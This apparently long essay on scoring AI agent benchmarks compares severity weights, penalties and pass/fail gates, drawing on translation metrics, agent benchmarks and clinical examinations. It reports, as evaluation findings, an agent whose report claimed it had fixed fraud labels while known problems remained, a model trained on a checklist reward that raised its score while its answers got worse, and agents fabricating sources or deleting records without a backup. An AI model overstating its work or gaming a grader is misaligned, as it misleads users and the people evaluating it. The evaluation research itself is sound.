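Translation evaluators used severity weights well before anyone graded AI agents. Under a framework called Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM), a person marks each error in a translation and labels its severity, and the score is a weighted count of the errors. *Experts, Errors, and Context* (2021), a large study of machine translation, fixed the weight of a minor error at 1 and tried weights from 1 to 10 for a major one, settling on 5. A passage too garbled to pick out separate errors counted as 25, and a minor punctuation error counted as 0.1.

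Many versions of MQM also have a "critical" level. The 2021 researchers dropped it because its definition often depends on the context, and they expected the line between major and critical to be highly subjective. *LQM* (2026) gives a critical error a weight of 25, and *Unify word-level and span-level tasks* (2023) gives it 10. Both give a major error 5, so a critical error counts as much as five major ones in the first scheme and two in the second. MQM is a good precedent for severity weights, but it has no standard weight for a critical failure.

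### Weights in agent benchmarks

Poeltl, Yen and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating AI Agents on Constructing Financial Spreadsheets Beyond Simple Verifiability*, introduced MBABench-2.0, a set of 101 tasks in which an agent builds a financial model from scratch. Each task has between 105 and 126 checklist items, drawn from a common list of 129. Hardly any workbook gets through a list that long. Even under a pass rule that tolerates a few violations, the best agent passes 16% of the tasks and many pass none, so the researchers also report a weighted score. Finance experts sorted the items into four levels:

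| Level | Items | Base weight |
|---|---|---|
| Ultra important | 12 | 12 |
| Highly important | 41 | 5 |
| Important | 52 | 2 |
| Not absolutely crucial | 24 | 1 |

The steps are uneven so that missing one top-level item lowers the score more than missing five "important" items in the same category.

Each of 12 categories has a fixed share of the total score, and the items in a category divide that share in proportion to their base weights. Accuracy's three items share 19% of the score, while formatting's 36 items share 9.5%. The researchers also cut the base weight of nine items to 35% of its normal value, because an agent can largely satisfy them by keeping what the starting workbook contains. When all items apply, an item's share of the score ranges from 0.08% for the right file extension to 10.36% for correct final calculations.

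The most important item counts about 130 times as much as the least important one, but a workbook that fails only the final calculations still scores almost 90%. That score can be fair, since one wrong answer fails the item and a task can have 130 questions. The score of an untouched starting workbook, generally around 50%, is harder to defend. Poeltl and colleagues warn that an unusable spreadsheet can get a deceptively high score, and their pass rule requires correct final calculations.

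The score is still useful for comparing agents that rarely pass. Claude Code running Fable 5.1 averaged 86.9 at low reasoning effort, 88.3 at high and 90.1 at maximum.

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *DeliverBench*, use weights that can be negative. Their benchmark has 11 long professional projects, such as financial due diligence and contract drafting. For the final delivery, each requirement has a whole-number weight from 1 to 10, and each listed fault has a weight from −1 to −10. The score is:

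Score = 100 × (weight of requirements met − weight of faults committed) / (total weight of requirements)

Results below 0 count as 0. *HealthBench* (Arora et al., 2025), a test of medical answers, used much the same arithmetic. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) describes its score for each question as the sum of the positive and negative weights of all the items that hold, divided by the sum of the positive weights.

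Liu and colleagues handle the worst failures with a separate check, which sets the whole project's score to zero if one of them occurs. The items for these failures have a weight of zero in the sum.

### How heavy the critical item must be

When two attempts are scored on the same checklist, the one whose missed items have the lower total weight scores higher. Attempt B missed three minor items with a total weight of 3, and Attempt A missed only the backup item, so B scores higher than A only if the backup item weighs more than 3. If it weighed exactly 3, like a major item, both attempts would score 15/18, or 83%.

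A weight of 10 is therefore more than enough for this pair, but it can be too low for others. If the agent in a third attempt, C, made and verified the backup and then stopped, it would score 10/25, or 40%, well below A's 60%. C would do little for the client, but it would put nothing at risk, whereas in A the agent deleted the only copy of the old records without knowing whether it could restore them. An evaluator who thinks a skipped backup should disqualify an attempt will want C to rank above A.

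To guarantee that, the backup has to weigh more than the other nine items combined, which total 15. In general, if the critical item has weight c and the others have total weight R, the best attempt without the backup scores R/(c + R) and the worst attempt with it scores c/(c + R). The second score is higher only if c is greater than R. With a weight of 16 for the backup, C scores 16/31, or 52%, and A scores 15/31, or 48%. Every attempt that makes the backup now ranks above every attempt that skips it.

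At that point the weight sorts attempts much as a gate would. The main difference is that a gate would give A zero, while the weighted average gives it 48%, which counts toward the agent's average over all tasks.

The difference grows if the checklist has several critical items. Suppose there are three, each with a weight of 16, and the rest still add up to 15. Any attempt that fails a critical item will rank below any attempt that passes all three. But an attempt that fails one critical item and passes everything else still scores 47/63, or 75%. So weights that are large enough to rank attempts correctly can still let an agent with a critical failure pass a release threshold of 70%.

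### Dilution by added items

Suppose someone adds 75 minor items to the migration checklist, and both attempts pass all of them. The total weight rises from 25 to 100. B scores 97% and A scores 90%, the same score A got from the plain pass ratio on the original list. B still ranks above A, but the missing backup lowers A's score by only 10 points instead of 40.

The evaluator would have to raise the weight of the backup from 10 to 60 to bring A back down to 60%, and above 90 to rank C above A. A fixed scale such as 10, 3 and 1 therefore makes the same omission lower the score more on a short checklist than on a long one. *DeliverBench* applies about 150 items to the final delivery of an average project. If all of their weights were positive, an item with the top weight of 10 could make up at most about 6% of the score.

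Some translation scores have the same problem with long texts. The *LQM* score starts at 100 and falls by the total error weight per 100 words. One critical error, with a weight of 25, lowers the score of a 50-word text to 50. In a 250-word text, the same error leaves a score of 90, even if it reverses the meaning of the most important sentence.

MBABench-2.0 largely avoids dilution by fixing each category's share of the score. Adding 75 formatting items would make each formatting item count for less, but correct final calculations would still be worth 10.36%. The migration checklist could work the same way, with 40% of the score for the backup and 60% for everything else. A would then score 60% no matter how many minor items the checklist gained. However, someone would have to decide how much each category is worth as well as each item. Whether people can set these weights reliably is a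 separate problem.

### Subtracting points for faults

*Beyond Single-shot Writing* (2026), which tests how well research agents revise their reports, scores negative items differently from missed positive ones. Committing the fault described in a negative item takes points away, and avoiding it adds nothing. Only positive items count towards the maximum score.

Suppose the migration checklist replaces the backup item with a fault, "the agent deleted records without a verified backup", with a weight of −10. The maximum is now 15. A scores (15 − 10)/15, or 33%, and B scores 12/15, or 80%. The same weight of 10 now lowers A's score by 67 percentage points instead of 40, because it is divided by 15 instead of 25.

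The choice also affects agents that do very little. If "did not delete records without a backup" were a positive item with a weight of 10, an agent that never started the task would score 40%. With a negative item that penalizes the deletion instead, that agent scores zero, which seems right. But Attempt C also scores zero, because making the backup no longer earns points.

Designers also have to decide whether scores can fall below zero. *DeliverBench* sets a minimum of zero, so an agent that has reached it loses nothing by committing more faults. *Beyond Fluency* (2026), a benchmark of Saudi dialect and culture, deliberately allows negative scores, on the grounds that a wrong answer with added fabrications is misleading, not just unhelpful.

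Subtracting a penalty works as a gate if the penalty is large enough and the score can't go below zero. In part of *Bank-World* (2026), a benchmark of banking tasks, the score is a weighted average between 0 and 1, minus 1 for each mandatory item the agent fails, with a minimum of zero. Failing one mandatory item therefore always gives a score of zero. The translation score in *MQM-APE* (2024) has a similar floor at −25, which a single critical error reaches. Five major errors or 25 minor ones give the same score.

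Sun (2026), in *SQBench*, keeps the penalty separate from the checklist. The benchmark has 220 office, research and software tasks. Each attempt first gets a Completion score between 0 and 1 for how well it meets the task's requirements, and then:

Performance = max(0, Completion − Risk Penalty)

The Risk Penalty is the sum of fixed deductions for ten kinds of failure. The deduction is 1.0 for deceiving the user or overstepping safety or authorisation limits, 0.8 for fabricating facts or sources, and 0.2 for a process that nobody can audit. In one case, an agent wrote a market research report that met every requirement and received a Completion score of 1.00. Some of the report's links were unverifiable or apparently made up, so a 0.8 penalty reduced its score to 0.20.

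Because these deductions are fixed amounts on a scale from 0 to 1, adding items to the checklist doesn't dilute them. But the score depends heavily on how the judge classifies a failure. If Completion were the pass ratio, Attempt A would start at 0.9. If the judge found that the agent had declared the job finished before completing a critical step, a 0.6 deduction would lower the score to 0.3. If the judge decided that deleting records without a backup overstepped a safety limit, the score would drop to zero. If the judge found neither, it would stay at 0.9.

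Sun acknowledges that nobody has calibrated the penalties against the severity of the failures, and ranks models by a stricter pass rate instead. Most penalties also aren't for grave failures. Of 2,348 results with full Completion, 113 received a penalty, and 92 of those involved inefficient use of resources, for which the penalty is only 0.3.

### Why omissions can stay cheap

Schemes that penalize bad acts can penalize omissions only lightly. In *SQBench*, a missing file mainly lowers Completion and brings a risk penalty only if there is separate evidence of risk. In a scheme with negative items, an agent that omits a requirement loses the points it could have earned, while an agent that tries and gets it wrong may lose those points and also receive a penalty.

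Penalizing a wrong answer more than a missing one is often sensible, because a client can see that a total is missing and ask for it, but may rely on a wrong one. However, this can reward an agent for leaving out anything difficult. Suppose a requirement is worth 1 point and a botched attempt at it triggers a fault worth −5. If the agent succeeds with probability p, trying earns p − 5(1 − p) points on average, which is positive only if p is above 5/6, or 83%. A less capable agent scores higher by leaving the requirement out. The client might prefer that caution for a figure in a report, but leaving out a safety check may be the most harmful thing the agent could do.

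Translation evaluators deal with this by counting an omission as an error. Under the MQM instructions in *Error Span Annotation* (2024), annotators attach the error to a special "missing" marker and can then grade its severity like that of any other error.

Checklist authors can also deduct points for unmet requirements. In *LecturaAgents*, Sesay, Yu and colleagues (2026) describe scoring AI-generated lectures by awarding 1, 3 or 5 points for each satisfied item and deducting between 0 and 5 for each unmet one, depending on severity. But their printed formula sums only the weights of satisfied items, so it is unclear how they applied the deductions.

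Deducting points for a failed item has the same effect on the ranking as giving the item a larger weight. If an item adds w points when the agent passes it and subtracts q points when the agent fails it, the difference between passing and failing is w + q, just as if the item had that weight. If every failed migration item subtracted its own weight, A would score (15 − 10)/25, or 20%, and B would score (22 − 3)/25, or 76%. The gap doubles from 28 percentage points to 56, but no two attempts change places. The backup item would still have to outweigh everything else for C to rank above A.

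### Heavier weights in training

Two experiments tested whether heavier weights stop a model from making up for important failures by passing easy items. Both trained models to write medical answers, not to act as agents.

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, with a weighted sum as the reward. The model's *HealthBench* score rose from 26.6 to 32.1, but its score on a separate set of physician-written items fell from 54.1 to 26.0. The researchers had also edited the untrained model's answers to 300 medical cases to see what the reward favoured. Naming a checklist item without analysing it raised the reward by 7.3 points, while deleting the key piece of advice lowered it by only 0.9.

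The researchers then tripled the weights of the critical items and gave formatting and duplicate items no weight. The physicians' score was 25.3, no better than before. But critical items made up only 13.5% of the checklists. If the original weights were roughly equal, the critical items together would have carried less than 40% of the total weight even after tripling. A single critical item still weighed far less than the other items combined, so the experiment is evidence against a moderate increase but doesn't rule out a much larger one.

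*Eat Your Precision* (Ryu, Kim and colleagues, 2026) raised the weights of items that describe something to avoid, which make up only 8.6% of RubricHub, a widely used collection of training checklists. A model judge preferred the trained model's answers to the original model's in 3.1% of comparisons with the ordinary weights and 8.5% with the heavier ones. On *HealthBench*, the same rate fell from 7.1% to 6.3%. With the heavier weights, the trained model's answers were still almost four times as long as the original model's.

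*RUBAS* (2026), a method for training agents to act safely, gives larger weights to actions such as calling the correct tool, so that they dominate their part of the score. If the agent violates a requirement marked as non-negotiable, the whole part containing it gets a penalty score instead of its weighted average.

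## The case for gates on critical items

Under a gate, an attempt that fails a critical item scores zero, and an attempt that passes every critical item still gets partial credit for the others. Suppose the backup is the only critical item on the migration checklist, and the score is the pass ratio multiplied by 1 if the backup was made and by 0 if it wasn't. Attempt A skipped the backup, so it scores 0 × 90% = 0. Attempt B made the backup and missed three minor items, so it scores 1 × 70% = 70%. Attempt C made the backup and then stopped, so it scores 1 × 10% = 10%.

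The case for this rule is that some failures cannot be made up for, while most can. Good comments in a script don't make up for losing customer records, but a script saved in the wrong folder takes someone only a minute to fix. The pass ratio deducts the same amount for both failures, and the all-must-pass rule fails the script for either one.

A gate also removes the need to work out how much weight the backup needs to outweigh everything else. Unlike a weight, it isn't diluted when items are added. If the checklist gains 75 minor items and both attempts pass them all, B rises to 96% and A stays at zero.

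The gate also improves incentives. The agent with only 90 minutes now scores zero if it skips the hour-long backup, but still scores 40% if it makes the backup first.

### A performance plan for an employee likely to sue

Maloo (2026), in *KWBench*, built a benchmark around a gate. Most of its 223 tasks come from real incidents at work, such as takeover offers, salary negotiations and board disputes. In each one the obvious reading of the request leads to a bad answer, and the prompt gives the model no warning. Every task has five mandatory items, five good-to-have items and five ideal ones. If any mandatory item fails, the score is zero. Otherwise:

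Score = 0.40 + 0.35g + 0.25i

Here g is the share of good-to-have items passed and i is the share of ideal items passed. An answer that passes only the mandatory items scores 40%.

In one task, a manager asks for the goals of a performance improvement plan for a senior engineer. Three colleagues have quit or transferred because of his behaviour. He is the only person who maintains several important systems, and he once sued a former employer for wrongful termination. An ordinary plan of this kind is a coaching document, with goals such as taking part constructively in code reviews. If this engineer sues, though, the plan will be evidence, so Maloo worked backwards from what he could argue in court:

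| Mandatory item | What can happen if the plan fails it |
|---|---|
| Every goal depends on the engineer alone | He says his colleagues refused to cooperate |
| Every goal is objective, so he either meets it or doesn't | He says the standard was vague or the manager was biased |
| Documenting his systems is a main goal | He keeps his leverage over systems nobody else understands |
| The answer notes the risk of a lawsuit and the need for a defensible record | The manager treats the plan as coaching |
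| No goal relies on peer reviews or the manager's opinion | He says his colleagues conspired against him |

The good-to-have items include weekly check-ins, and the ideal ones include neutral wording for the meeting where the manager presents the plan.

A draft that passes all five mandatory items, four good-to-have items and two ideal ones scores 0.40 + 0.28 + 0.10 = 0.78, or 78%. Adding a goal to finish a joint project with a colleague by a fixed date makes the first mandatory item fail, because the goal is objective but depends on someone else. The score then drops to zero. Under the pass ratio, the same change would lower the score only from 11/15 (73%) to 10/15 (67%). Maloo justifies the larger drop by arguing that a plaintiff needs to find only one weakness.

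All 16 models in the test scored zero on this task. They wrote conventional plans with collaborative and subjective goals, and Maloo estimates that those plans would have scored 40% to 60% without the gate.

### Good work on the wrong problem

Across the whole benchmark, the best model passed the gate on 27.9% of tasks. The last column below is worked out from the formula and shows how many of the other items the passing answers met, with good-to-have items counting for slightly more than ideal ones:

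| Model | Tasks that passed the gate | Average score on those tasks | Other items met on those tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 27.9% | 82.6% | 71% |
| GPT-5.4 | 21.1% | 84.1% | 74% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 15.7% | 76.6% | 61% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 11.8% | 71.7% | 53% |

The answers that scored zero still met roughly half of the non-mandatory items. Opus met about 60% of the good-to-have items on the 158 tasks where it failed the gate, not far below the 71% it met on the tasks where it passed. An average over those items would therefore do little to distinguish answers to the right problem from answers to the wrong one. If the formula awarded its first 0.40 in proportion to the mandatory items met, an answer that missed one of them but met 60% of the good-to-have items and half of the ideal ones would score 66%.

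Maloo also points out that scores after the gate converge. The top 12 models average 79%, with a standard deviation of 3.8 points, which Maloo takes as a sign that the models differ in recognising the problem but hardly at all in carrying out the work. This evidence is weaker than it looks because every passing answer starts from 40%, which narrows the differences between scores. The shares of other items met range from 53% to 74%. The averages also cover different tasks for each model. On the 26 tasks that both Opus and GPT-5.4 passed, which allow a fairer comparison, they averaged 81.6% and 81.9%, so the convergence holds for at least those two models.

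The pass rates are somewhat inflated because Maloo ran each model three times on the full set and reported the best run, although the best and worst runs usually differed by only one to three points. The test also has no human baseline, so nobody knows how many experienced managers would pass the gate on the engineer's plan.

### Gates on coding work

A gate need not lead to an average at all. Heiner, Niebres and colleagues (2026), in *sudo L7*, use one to decide whether a coding agent's attempt passes or fails. Staff-level engineers wrote the 60 tasks, mostly in private production code, and checklists with 1,287 items in total. Ninety of these are extra credit. The rest have one of four severities:

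| Severity | Meaning | Items | Can fail the attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crux | The point of the task | 69 | Yes |
| Critical | Missing it sinks the work | 305 | Yes |
| Major | Missing it may sink the work | 632 | No |
| Minor | Worth getting right, rarely decisive | 191 | No |

An attempt passes only if it fully meets every crux and critical item, so 374 items act as gates, about six per task. Incomplete work can still pass, because an attempt can miss every major item, including ones that might have caused it to fail.

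The judge, a language model that can run the agent's code, does not receive the severities. A program applies them after the judge gives its verdicts, so the researchers can rescore old attempts under a different rule without judging them again. Hiding the severities should also make the judge less likely to grade an item leniently because failing it would fail the whole attempt.

Of the 374 gating items, 203 (54%) test something other than whether the code works. Items on truthful reporting are the most likely to be gates. Of these, 66 of 90 (73%) can fail an attempt, compared with 171 of the 391 items on working code (44%). Claude Fable 5.2 had the highest pass rate on the November 2026 leaderboard, at 52.2%.

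These gates catch failures that a program's tests would miss. In one task, the user asks the agent to fix a typo in a configuration file. The edit takes seconds, but deploying it could replace the load balancer, the component that spreads traffic across servers. The checklist covers whether the agent points out this risk before anyone deploys the change.

Heiner and colleagues describe a closely related benchmark, Cognition's FrontierCode, in which the maintainers of software projects write the items. Some items are blocking, and a patch that misses any of them scores zero. A gate suits this benchmark because it measures whether a maintainer would merge the patch, and one unacceptable fault is enough for a maintainer to reject it. FrontierCode grades only the patch, while *sudo L7* also covers what the agent did along the way and what it told the user.

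### What a failed item costs

Evaluators' penalties for a failed critical item range from a zero for the whole project to the loss of a few related items. *DeliverBench* gives a whole project of 6 to 21 subtasks a zero for a fatal failure, but only two of the 77 final scores that Liu and colleagues report are zero, so the gates triggered at most twice.

An early version of the pass-or-fail gate appears in *CFBench* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025), a set of 1,000 Chinese instructions. Each instruction has about four items on average, just under two of them primary and the rest secondary. A response that fails any primary item fails the instruction. If it meets them all, its score is 0.5 + 0.5A, where A is the share of secondary items met. It passes if the score is above 0.8, which requires meeting more than 60% of the secondary items. The researchers chose the threshold from user feedback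 about how much people tolerate.

This rule is stricter than the pass ratio and more lenient than requiring every item. DeepSeek-R1, the best model in the test, met an average of 90.8% of the items per instruction, met every item on 69.9% of instructions, and passed 78.3% of instructions under the priority rule. When three experts rated a smaller model's responses, the automatic pass-or-fail results agreed well with their ratings (kappa = 0.77).

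A milder approach is to void only the items that depend on the failed one. *Benchmarking Complex Instruction-Following with Multiple Constraints Composition* (Wen, Ke et al., 2024) does this for instructions with several steps or conditions. One instruction asks for a description of a painting in under 100 words. If the painting contains an animal, the response should then describe it in Chinese. If not, the response should give the work's year, background and impact. For the *Mona Lisa*, the checklist has ten items. A response whose only failure is exceeding the word limit scores 9/10. A response that wrongly treats the painting as containing an animal fails that item and the six that depend on it, so it scores 3/10 even if it mentions the right year.

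To test the rule, Wen and colleagues asked people to pick the better response in each of 500 pairs. Scores that accounted for dependencies matched people's choices 61.4% of the time, compared with 57.4% for the same verdicts without the rule. The gain is small and comes from written responses, where an early mistake undermines what follows. Safeguards work differently. The other nine migration items can all pass without the backup, so A would keep its 90%. It would score zero only if the evaluator treated the migration as a fixed sequence that starts with the backup and made every other item depend on it.

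Applied to the migration, the designs give quite different results:

| Rule | A (no backup) | B (three minor items missed) | C (backup only) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gate, then pass ratio | 0% | 70% | 10% |
| Maloo's formula | 0% | 88% | 40% |
| Zhang and colleagues' priority rule | Fail | Pass | Fail |
| Heiner and colleagues' pass rule | Fail | Pass | Fail |
| Void dependent items only | 90% | 70% | 10% |

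The three major items count as good-to-have in Maloo's formula, and the six minor ones count as ideal. Moving every record into the new database counts as the crux in Heiner and colleagues' rule. Without that crux, C would pass, because it met the only critical item and no other item could fail it. When a gate decides the whole result, the gating items have to include the purpose of the task as well as its safeguards.

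### Critical actions in clinical examinations

Teachers of medicine and nursing have long used gates in practical examinations. In an objective structured clinical examination, or OSCE, examiners mark students as they carry out tasks at a series of stations. At the Norwegian university described in *The Storm Within*, first-year nursing students need at least 60% at every station, but they fail whatever their mark if they make certain errors, such as giving an injection without checking the medicine or the patient's identity, or contaminating a sterile needle. A student who makes such an error has to repeat the entire examination.

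In *Developing physiotherapy student safety skills in readiness for clinical placement*, students fail if they score less than five out of ten or breach safe practice, for instance by leaving the brakes off a bed. *Use of Objective Structured Clinical Examination (OSCE)* describes a Nigerian training programme for fitting hormonal contraceptive devices that uses a 62-step checklist. To pass, a trainee must correctly perform every critical step and at least 80% of the others. Anyone who fails gets further training and can try the station again.

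Gates have support in the literature on pass marks. *Setting mastery learning standards* argues that patient safety justifies requiring students to pass every item that affects clinical outcomes. The Academy of Medical Royal Colleges' *Guidance for standard setting* observes that examiners tend to prefer partly compensatory standards, which combine a pass mark for the total with further conditions, as a gate followed by an average does. This precedent shows that a profession with lives at stake finds gates workable, but the examinations do not test whether students who pass a gate later harm fewer patients.

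### A cliff between similar attempts

Critics of gates can object that two nearly identical attempts may get very different scores. Suppose two agents both make a backup and complete the rest of the migration, but only one checks that the backup works. If the gate requires a verified backup, that agent scores 100% and the other scores zero, even if the unchecked backup also works and both clients are equally well off.

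A case from *sudo L7* is harder to dismiss, because the attempt that failed had repaired more than the other. The task was to make the fraud labels in a set of training data trustworthy. Claude Opus 5.5 made the failed attempt, and its report opened with "I've fixed the fraud labeling" while known problems remained. Claude Sonnet 5.5 fixed only one real bug, but it added checks that would expose other faults, and its report explained which repairs were impossible without the real data. Heiner and colleagues defend the result by comparing Opus's report to a colleague's, in which one overstated claim makes a reviewer doubt the rest.

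That defence is convincing here, because a user who believed Opus might train a fraud detector on bad labels, while Sonnet's user would know what was left to do. If nobody can rely on the repairs, they are worth less than the amount of work suggests. A similar argument applies to the unchecked backup. The agent deleted the old records without knowing whether anyone could recover them, so a good outcome would have been luck.

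A gate's sudden drop in score is harder to defend when the critical item is a matter of degree. If an item requires a backup less than 24 hours old, a 25-hour-old backup fails just like one from last year. Nolan and Berwick faced the same complaint about late foot examinations. Evaluators can avoid much of this problem by using gates only for things that either happened or didn't, and weights for the rest. The sudden drop is also less of a problem when somebody has to make a yes-or-no decision anyway, such as whether to release an agent or merge a patch.

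### Detail below the gate

An attempt that misses one critical item gets the same zero as an attempt that misses five. On hard tasks, this can hide most of what an evaluator wants to know. *KWBench* has 223 tasks, including 107 that none of the 16 models passed, so every model gets the same score on nearly half the benchmark. A developer whose model goes from passing one mandatory item to passing four on those tasks will see no change in its score.

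The usual reply is to report more than one number. The gate rate, which is the share of attempts that pass the gate, measures how often the work is acceptable, and the average score of those attempts measures how good the acceptable work is. Maloo publishes both. The average is misleading without the gate rate, because an agent can raise it by passing only easy tasks. Suppose an agent passes the gate on 20 tasks out of 100 and averages 85% on them. If it improves enough to pass 20 harder tasks as well, with an average of 65% on those, its gate rate rises from 20% to 40% but its average after the gate falls from 85% to 75%. The combined score, which counts failures as zeros, rises from 17% to 30%.

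Neither figure describes the failed attempts, so an evaluator can publish the ungated score as well. Liu and colleagues calculate their separate scores for correctness, completeness and other qualities before applying the fatal gates. *SkillForgeBench* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), which tests eight agents on 842 tasks, reports the share of individual items met alongside the all-must-pass result. The agents met 70.0% to 85.7% of items but completed only 12.6% to 40.9% of tasks in full.

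The detail that a gate discards matters more for training than for a leaderboard, because a model learns nothing from a group of attempts that all score zero. *sudo L7* therefore produces a severity-weighted score with partial credit as a training reward, and keeps the gate for the published pass rate.

### When nearly everything is critical

A gate with enough critical items turns into the all-must-pass rule. This happened in *Mastery Learning Ensures Correct Personal Protective Equipment Use in Simulated Clinical Encounters*, a study of how 117 emergency physicians put on and took off protective equipment for COVID-19. The standard-setting process classed 19 of the 21 checklist items as critical for safety. The pass mark for the other two was 90.2%, which requires doing both, so the overall pass mark was 100%.

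Before training, the physicians averaged 73.1%, and only three of the 117 met the standard. Common errors included not checking the mask's seal and not cleaning the inner gloves. A strict standard makes sense here because a single lapse can expose a doctor to infection, and the purpose was to train people until they got everything right. It would be almost useless for comparing the physicians before training, since 114 of them would get the same result.

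Requiring a model to pass even five critical items can greatly lower its pass rate. If a model passed each mandatory item in *KWBench* 77% of the time, and the items were independent, it would pass all five on about 27% of tasks, close to the benchmark's best result. A low pass rate on the gate can therefore come from one serious misunderstanding or from ordinary misses that add up.

Some of the mandatory items also do not seem critical. In a task about a short seller, an investor who profits if a company's share price falls, the answer must recommend that the company buy back its own shares. Advice that avoided every trap but proposed a different financial response would score zero. In the engineer's plan, goals that met the other four requirements would be just as defensible without a note about the lawsuit. Such a note might even help the engineer if his lawyers obtained it.

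One remedy is a stricter test for what counts as critical. In the patient-safety method used in *Comparison of Standard Setting Procedures to Establish Defensible Passing Standards*, judges consider whether a patient would be at risk if the student performed an item inconsistently, ineffectively or not at all. An item becomes essential only if every judge says yes. Another remedy is to add a category for important items that do not gate, like the 632 major items in *sudo L7*, so that authors can mark a requirement as important without making it critical.

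Using gates sparingly has its own risk, because a gate cannot catch a failure that nobody listed. *Checklists for assessment and certification of clinical procedural skills omit essential competencies*, from the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ), describes a review that found many checklists left out important safety steps such as handwashing. Examiners sometimes fill such gaps themselves. At the medical school in *Using cultural historical activity theory to reflect on the sociocultural complexities*, most examiners said students had to practise safely to pass, although the marking sheet had no specific item for safety.

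## How much of a skipped critical item does averaging hide?

In the invented migration example, attempt A scores 90% without a backup. The case for gates is much stronger if real scores hide critical failures too. People who distrust averages tend to claim both that high averages often hide missed items and that they often hide missed critical items. Plenty of evidence supports the first claim, but the second is harder to test because it requires a record of how serious each miss was.

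### How much credit a checklist leaves

Aich and colleagues define a measure called failure score retention. It is the largest share of the score that an attempt can keep after failing exactly one core item and passing everything else. If all the weights are positive, the formula is:

Failure score retention = 1 − (weight of the lightest core item / total weight)

For the migration checklist, the result depends on the weights and on which items count as core:

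| | Only the backup is core | The backup and the three major items are core |
|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 90% | 90% |
| Weights of 10, 3 and 1 | 60% | 88% |

With severity weights and one core item, retention is 1 − 10/25 = 60%, which is Attempt A's score. If the major items are also core, retention rises to 88% even though the backup's weight is unchanged, because the measure always uses the lightest core item.

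Aich and colleagues illustrate the problem with a memo that must recommend whether to freeze a project for outside review. In a good checklist, the right recommendation is worth five of the nine points, so a memo with the wrong one can score at most 44%. In a bad checklist, the recommendation is worth one point out of 16, while the filename, an error figure and clear headings are worth five each, so a memo with the wrong recommendation can still score 94%.

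Real checklists are close to the bad one. The researchers took 60 expert-written checklists, half from GDPval, a set of professional tasks, and half from Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks. Mean retention was 95.0%, so an attempt could fail a core item and lose only five points on average.

This is a worst case, and the broad definition of a core item makes it look worse. For each task, GPT-5.5 played five experts, such as a cardiologist and a documentation auditor for a review of ambulance care. An item was core if at least three of the five voted it essential. Core items carried 83.5% of the weight on average, so the lightest of them may be far from critical.

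Checklist length accounts for much of the rest. The researchers deleted half of the items from each list, an average of 7.3, which implies about 14 items per list. With 14 equally weighted items, an attempt that fails only one still scores 93%. The experts' weights made the lightest core item worth about 5% of the score instead of 7%. This is a fairly small distortion, although some experts gave more weight to less essential items.

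In another experiment, the researchers moved weight away from the core items on 35 checklists. The core items' share of the weight fell from 72% to 8%, but retention, already near its ceiling, rose only from 95.6% to 99.6%.

An average can therefore hide one core failure on almost any checklist of ordinary length. But if agents that miss a core item usually fail many other items too, their scores will be low anyway.

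### Attempts that miss something

Wang, Lv and colleagues (2026), in *Act As a Real Researcher*, tested agents on 82 tasks that a research intern might do, such as checking a draft table against experiment logs. Each task has about six or seven tests, and an attempt succeeds only if it passes them all. The researchers scored 20 combinations of model and harness both ways. Four of them show the range:

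| Model and harness | Tests passed | Tasks passed in full | Gap in points | Tests passed on failed tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7, Mini-SWE-Agent | 89.7% | 68.3% | 21.4 | 65.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Code | 82.8% | 52.4% | 30.4 | 61.6% |
| Kimi K2.6, Mini-SWE-Agent | 76.9% | 56.4% | 20.5 | 51.9% |
| Qwen3-Next-80B, Mini-SWE-Agent | 75.8% | 39.9% | 35.9 | 61.3% |

Wang and colleagues report that the gap ranges from 21.7 to 35.9 points, but three of their 20 results are below that range, the lowest being 19.1. The gap was larger in *SkillForgeBench*.

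The gap is roughly the share of tasks the agent failed, multiplied by the share of tests it passed on those tasks. Opus failed 31.7% of the tasks and passed 65.5% of the tests on them, which gives 21 points. A large gap means the agent fails many tasks but passes many of the tests on them. The gap doesn't measure how serious the failures are.

Judging by Wang and colleagues' own figures, the failed attempts missed two or three tests, although the paper also describes them as tripping on a single test. Each task has six or seven tests, and the agent passed 52% to 66% of them in those attempts. A score that low on one attempt would make most people look more closely. These failures are hidden mainly by averaging across tasks. From a score of 89.7%, a reader can't tell that the agent got something wrong, or left it out, on nearly a third of its tasks.

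A single attempt can also score high despite missing an item. In Koc and colleagues' restaurant task, at least two thirds of the attempts that scored 89% or more had missed an item, usually the one on source files, which is not critical.

These results show that high averages often hide missed items, but not that the missed items are critical. The tests in *Act As a Real Researcher* have no severity labels, so a badly named file counts the same toward the gap as a ruined experiment.

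One of its tasks does involve a plainly critical failure. The agent has to review a manuscript whose data all end in the same decimal digits, which strongly suggests that someone made the results up. The instructions call for a low score if there is any serious issue. Only Claude Opus 4.7 in Claude Code noticed the pattern, while the other agents wrote about smaller flaws. This is probably the task that Wang and colleagues list elsewhere as passed by only one of 20 agents, with an average of 45% of tests passed. If so, the average score was too low to hide that the agents had missed the manuscript's most important problem.

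### Right decisions and unfinished work

*Bank-World* offers better evidence on critical items because it applies a gate to requirements it marks as mandatory. Its 50 tasks take place in two simulated banks, where agents can search records and policies, post transactions and send messages. In 25 single-turn tasks, the agent gets one assignment and no further instructions. In the other 25, a simulated manager answers questions, approves payments and sometimes changes the instructions partway through. Four models (Gemini 4 Argon, Claude Opus 5.5, Grok 4.7 and GPT-6.1 Sol) attempted every task eight times, making 1,600 attempts in total.

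Every single-turn task has two mandatory items: reaching the right main decision and carrying out the required actions, such as paying a supplier or opening a follow-up request. The main decision was acceptable in 574 of the 800 single-turn attempts. In 173 of those (30%), the agent had not completed the required actions. The share ranged from 26% for GPT-6.1 Sol to 38% for Grok 4.7. Programs check at least part of the required actions on every task, so this count doesn't depend only on a model's judgement.

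The required-actions item carries 14% to 20% of the weight. Without the gate, an attempt that failed only that item would still score 80% to 86%, even though the agent had not done what the bank needed.

Three of the 25 tasks account for 83 of the 173 cases. In one, the agent must sort a customer's receipts into those with evidence and those still unexplained, then open follow-up requirements for the unexplained ones. The main answer was right in 30 of 32 attempts, but only one attempt completed the task. Some agents confused the customer's identifier with the draft record's, some never updated the draft, and some created follow-ups without linking them to the customer's workflow. A manager who read only the analysis would have little reason to suspect that the follow-up had gone wrong.

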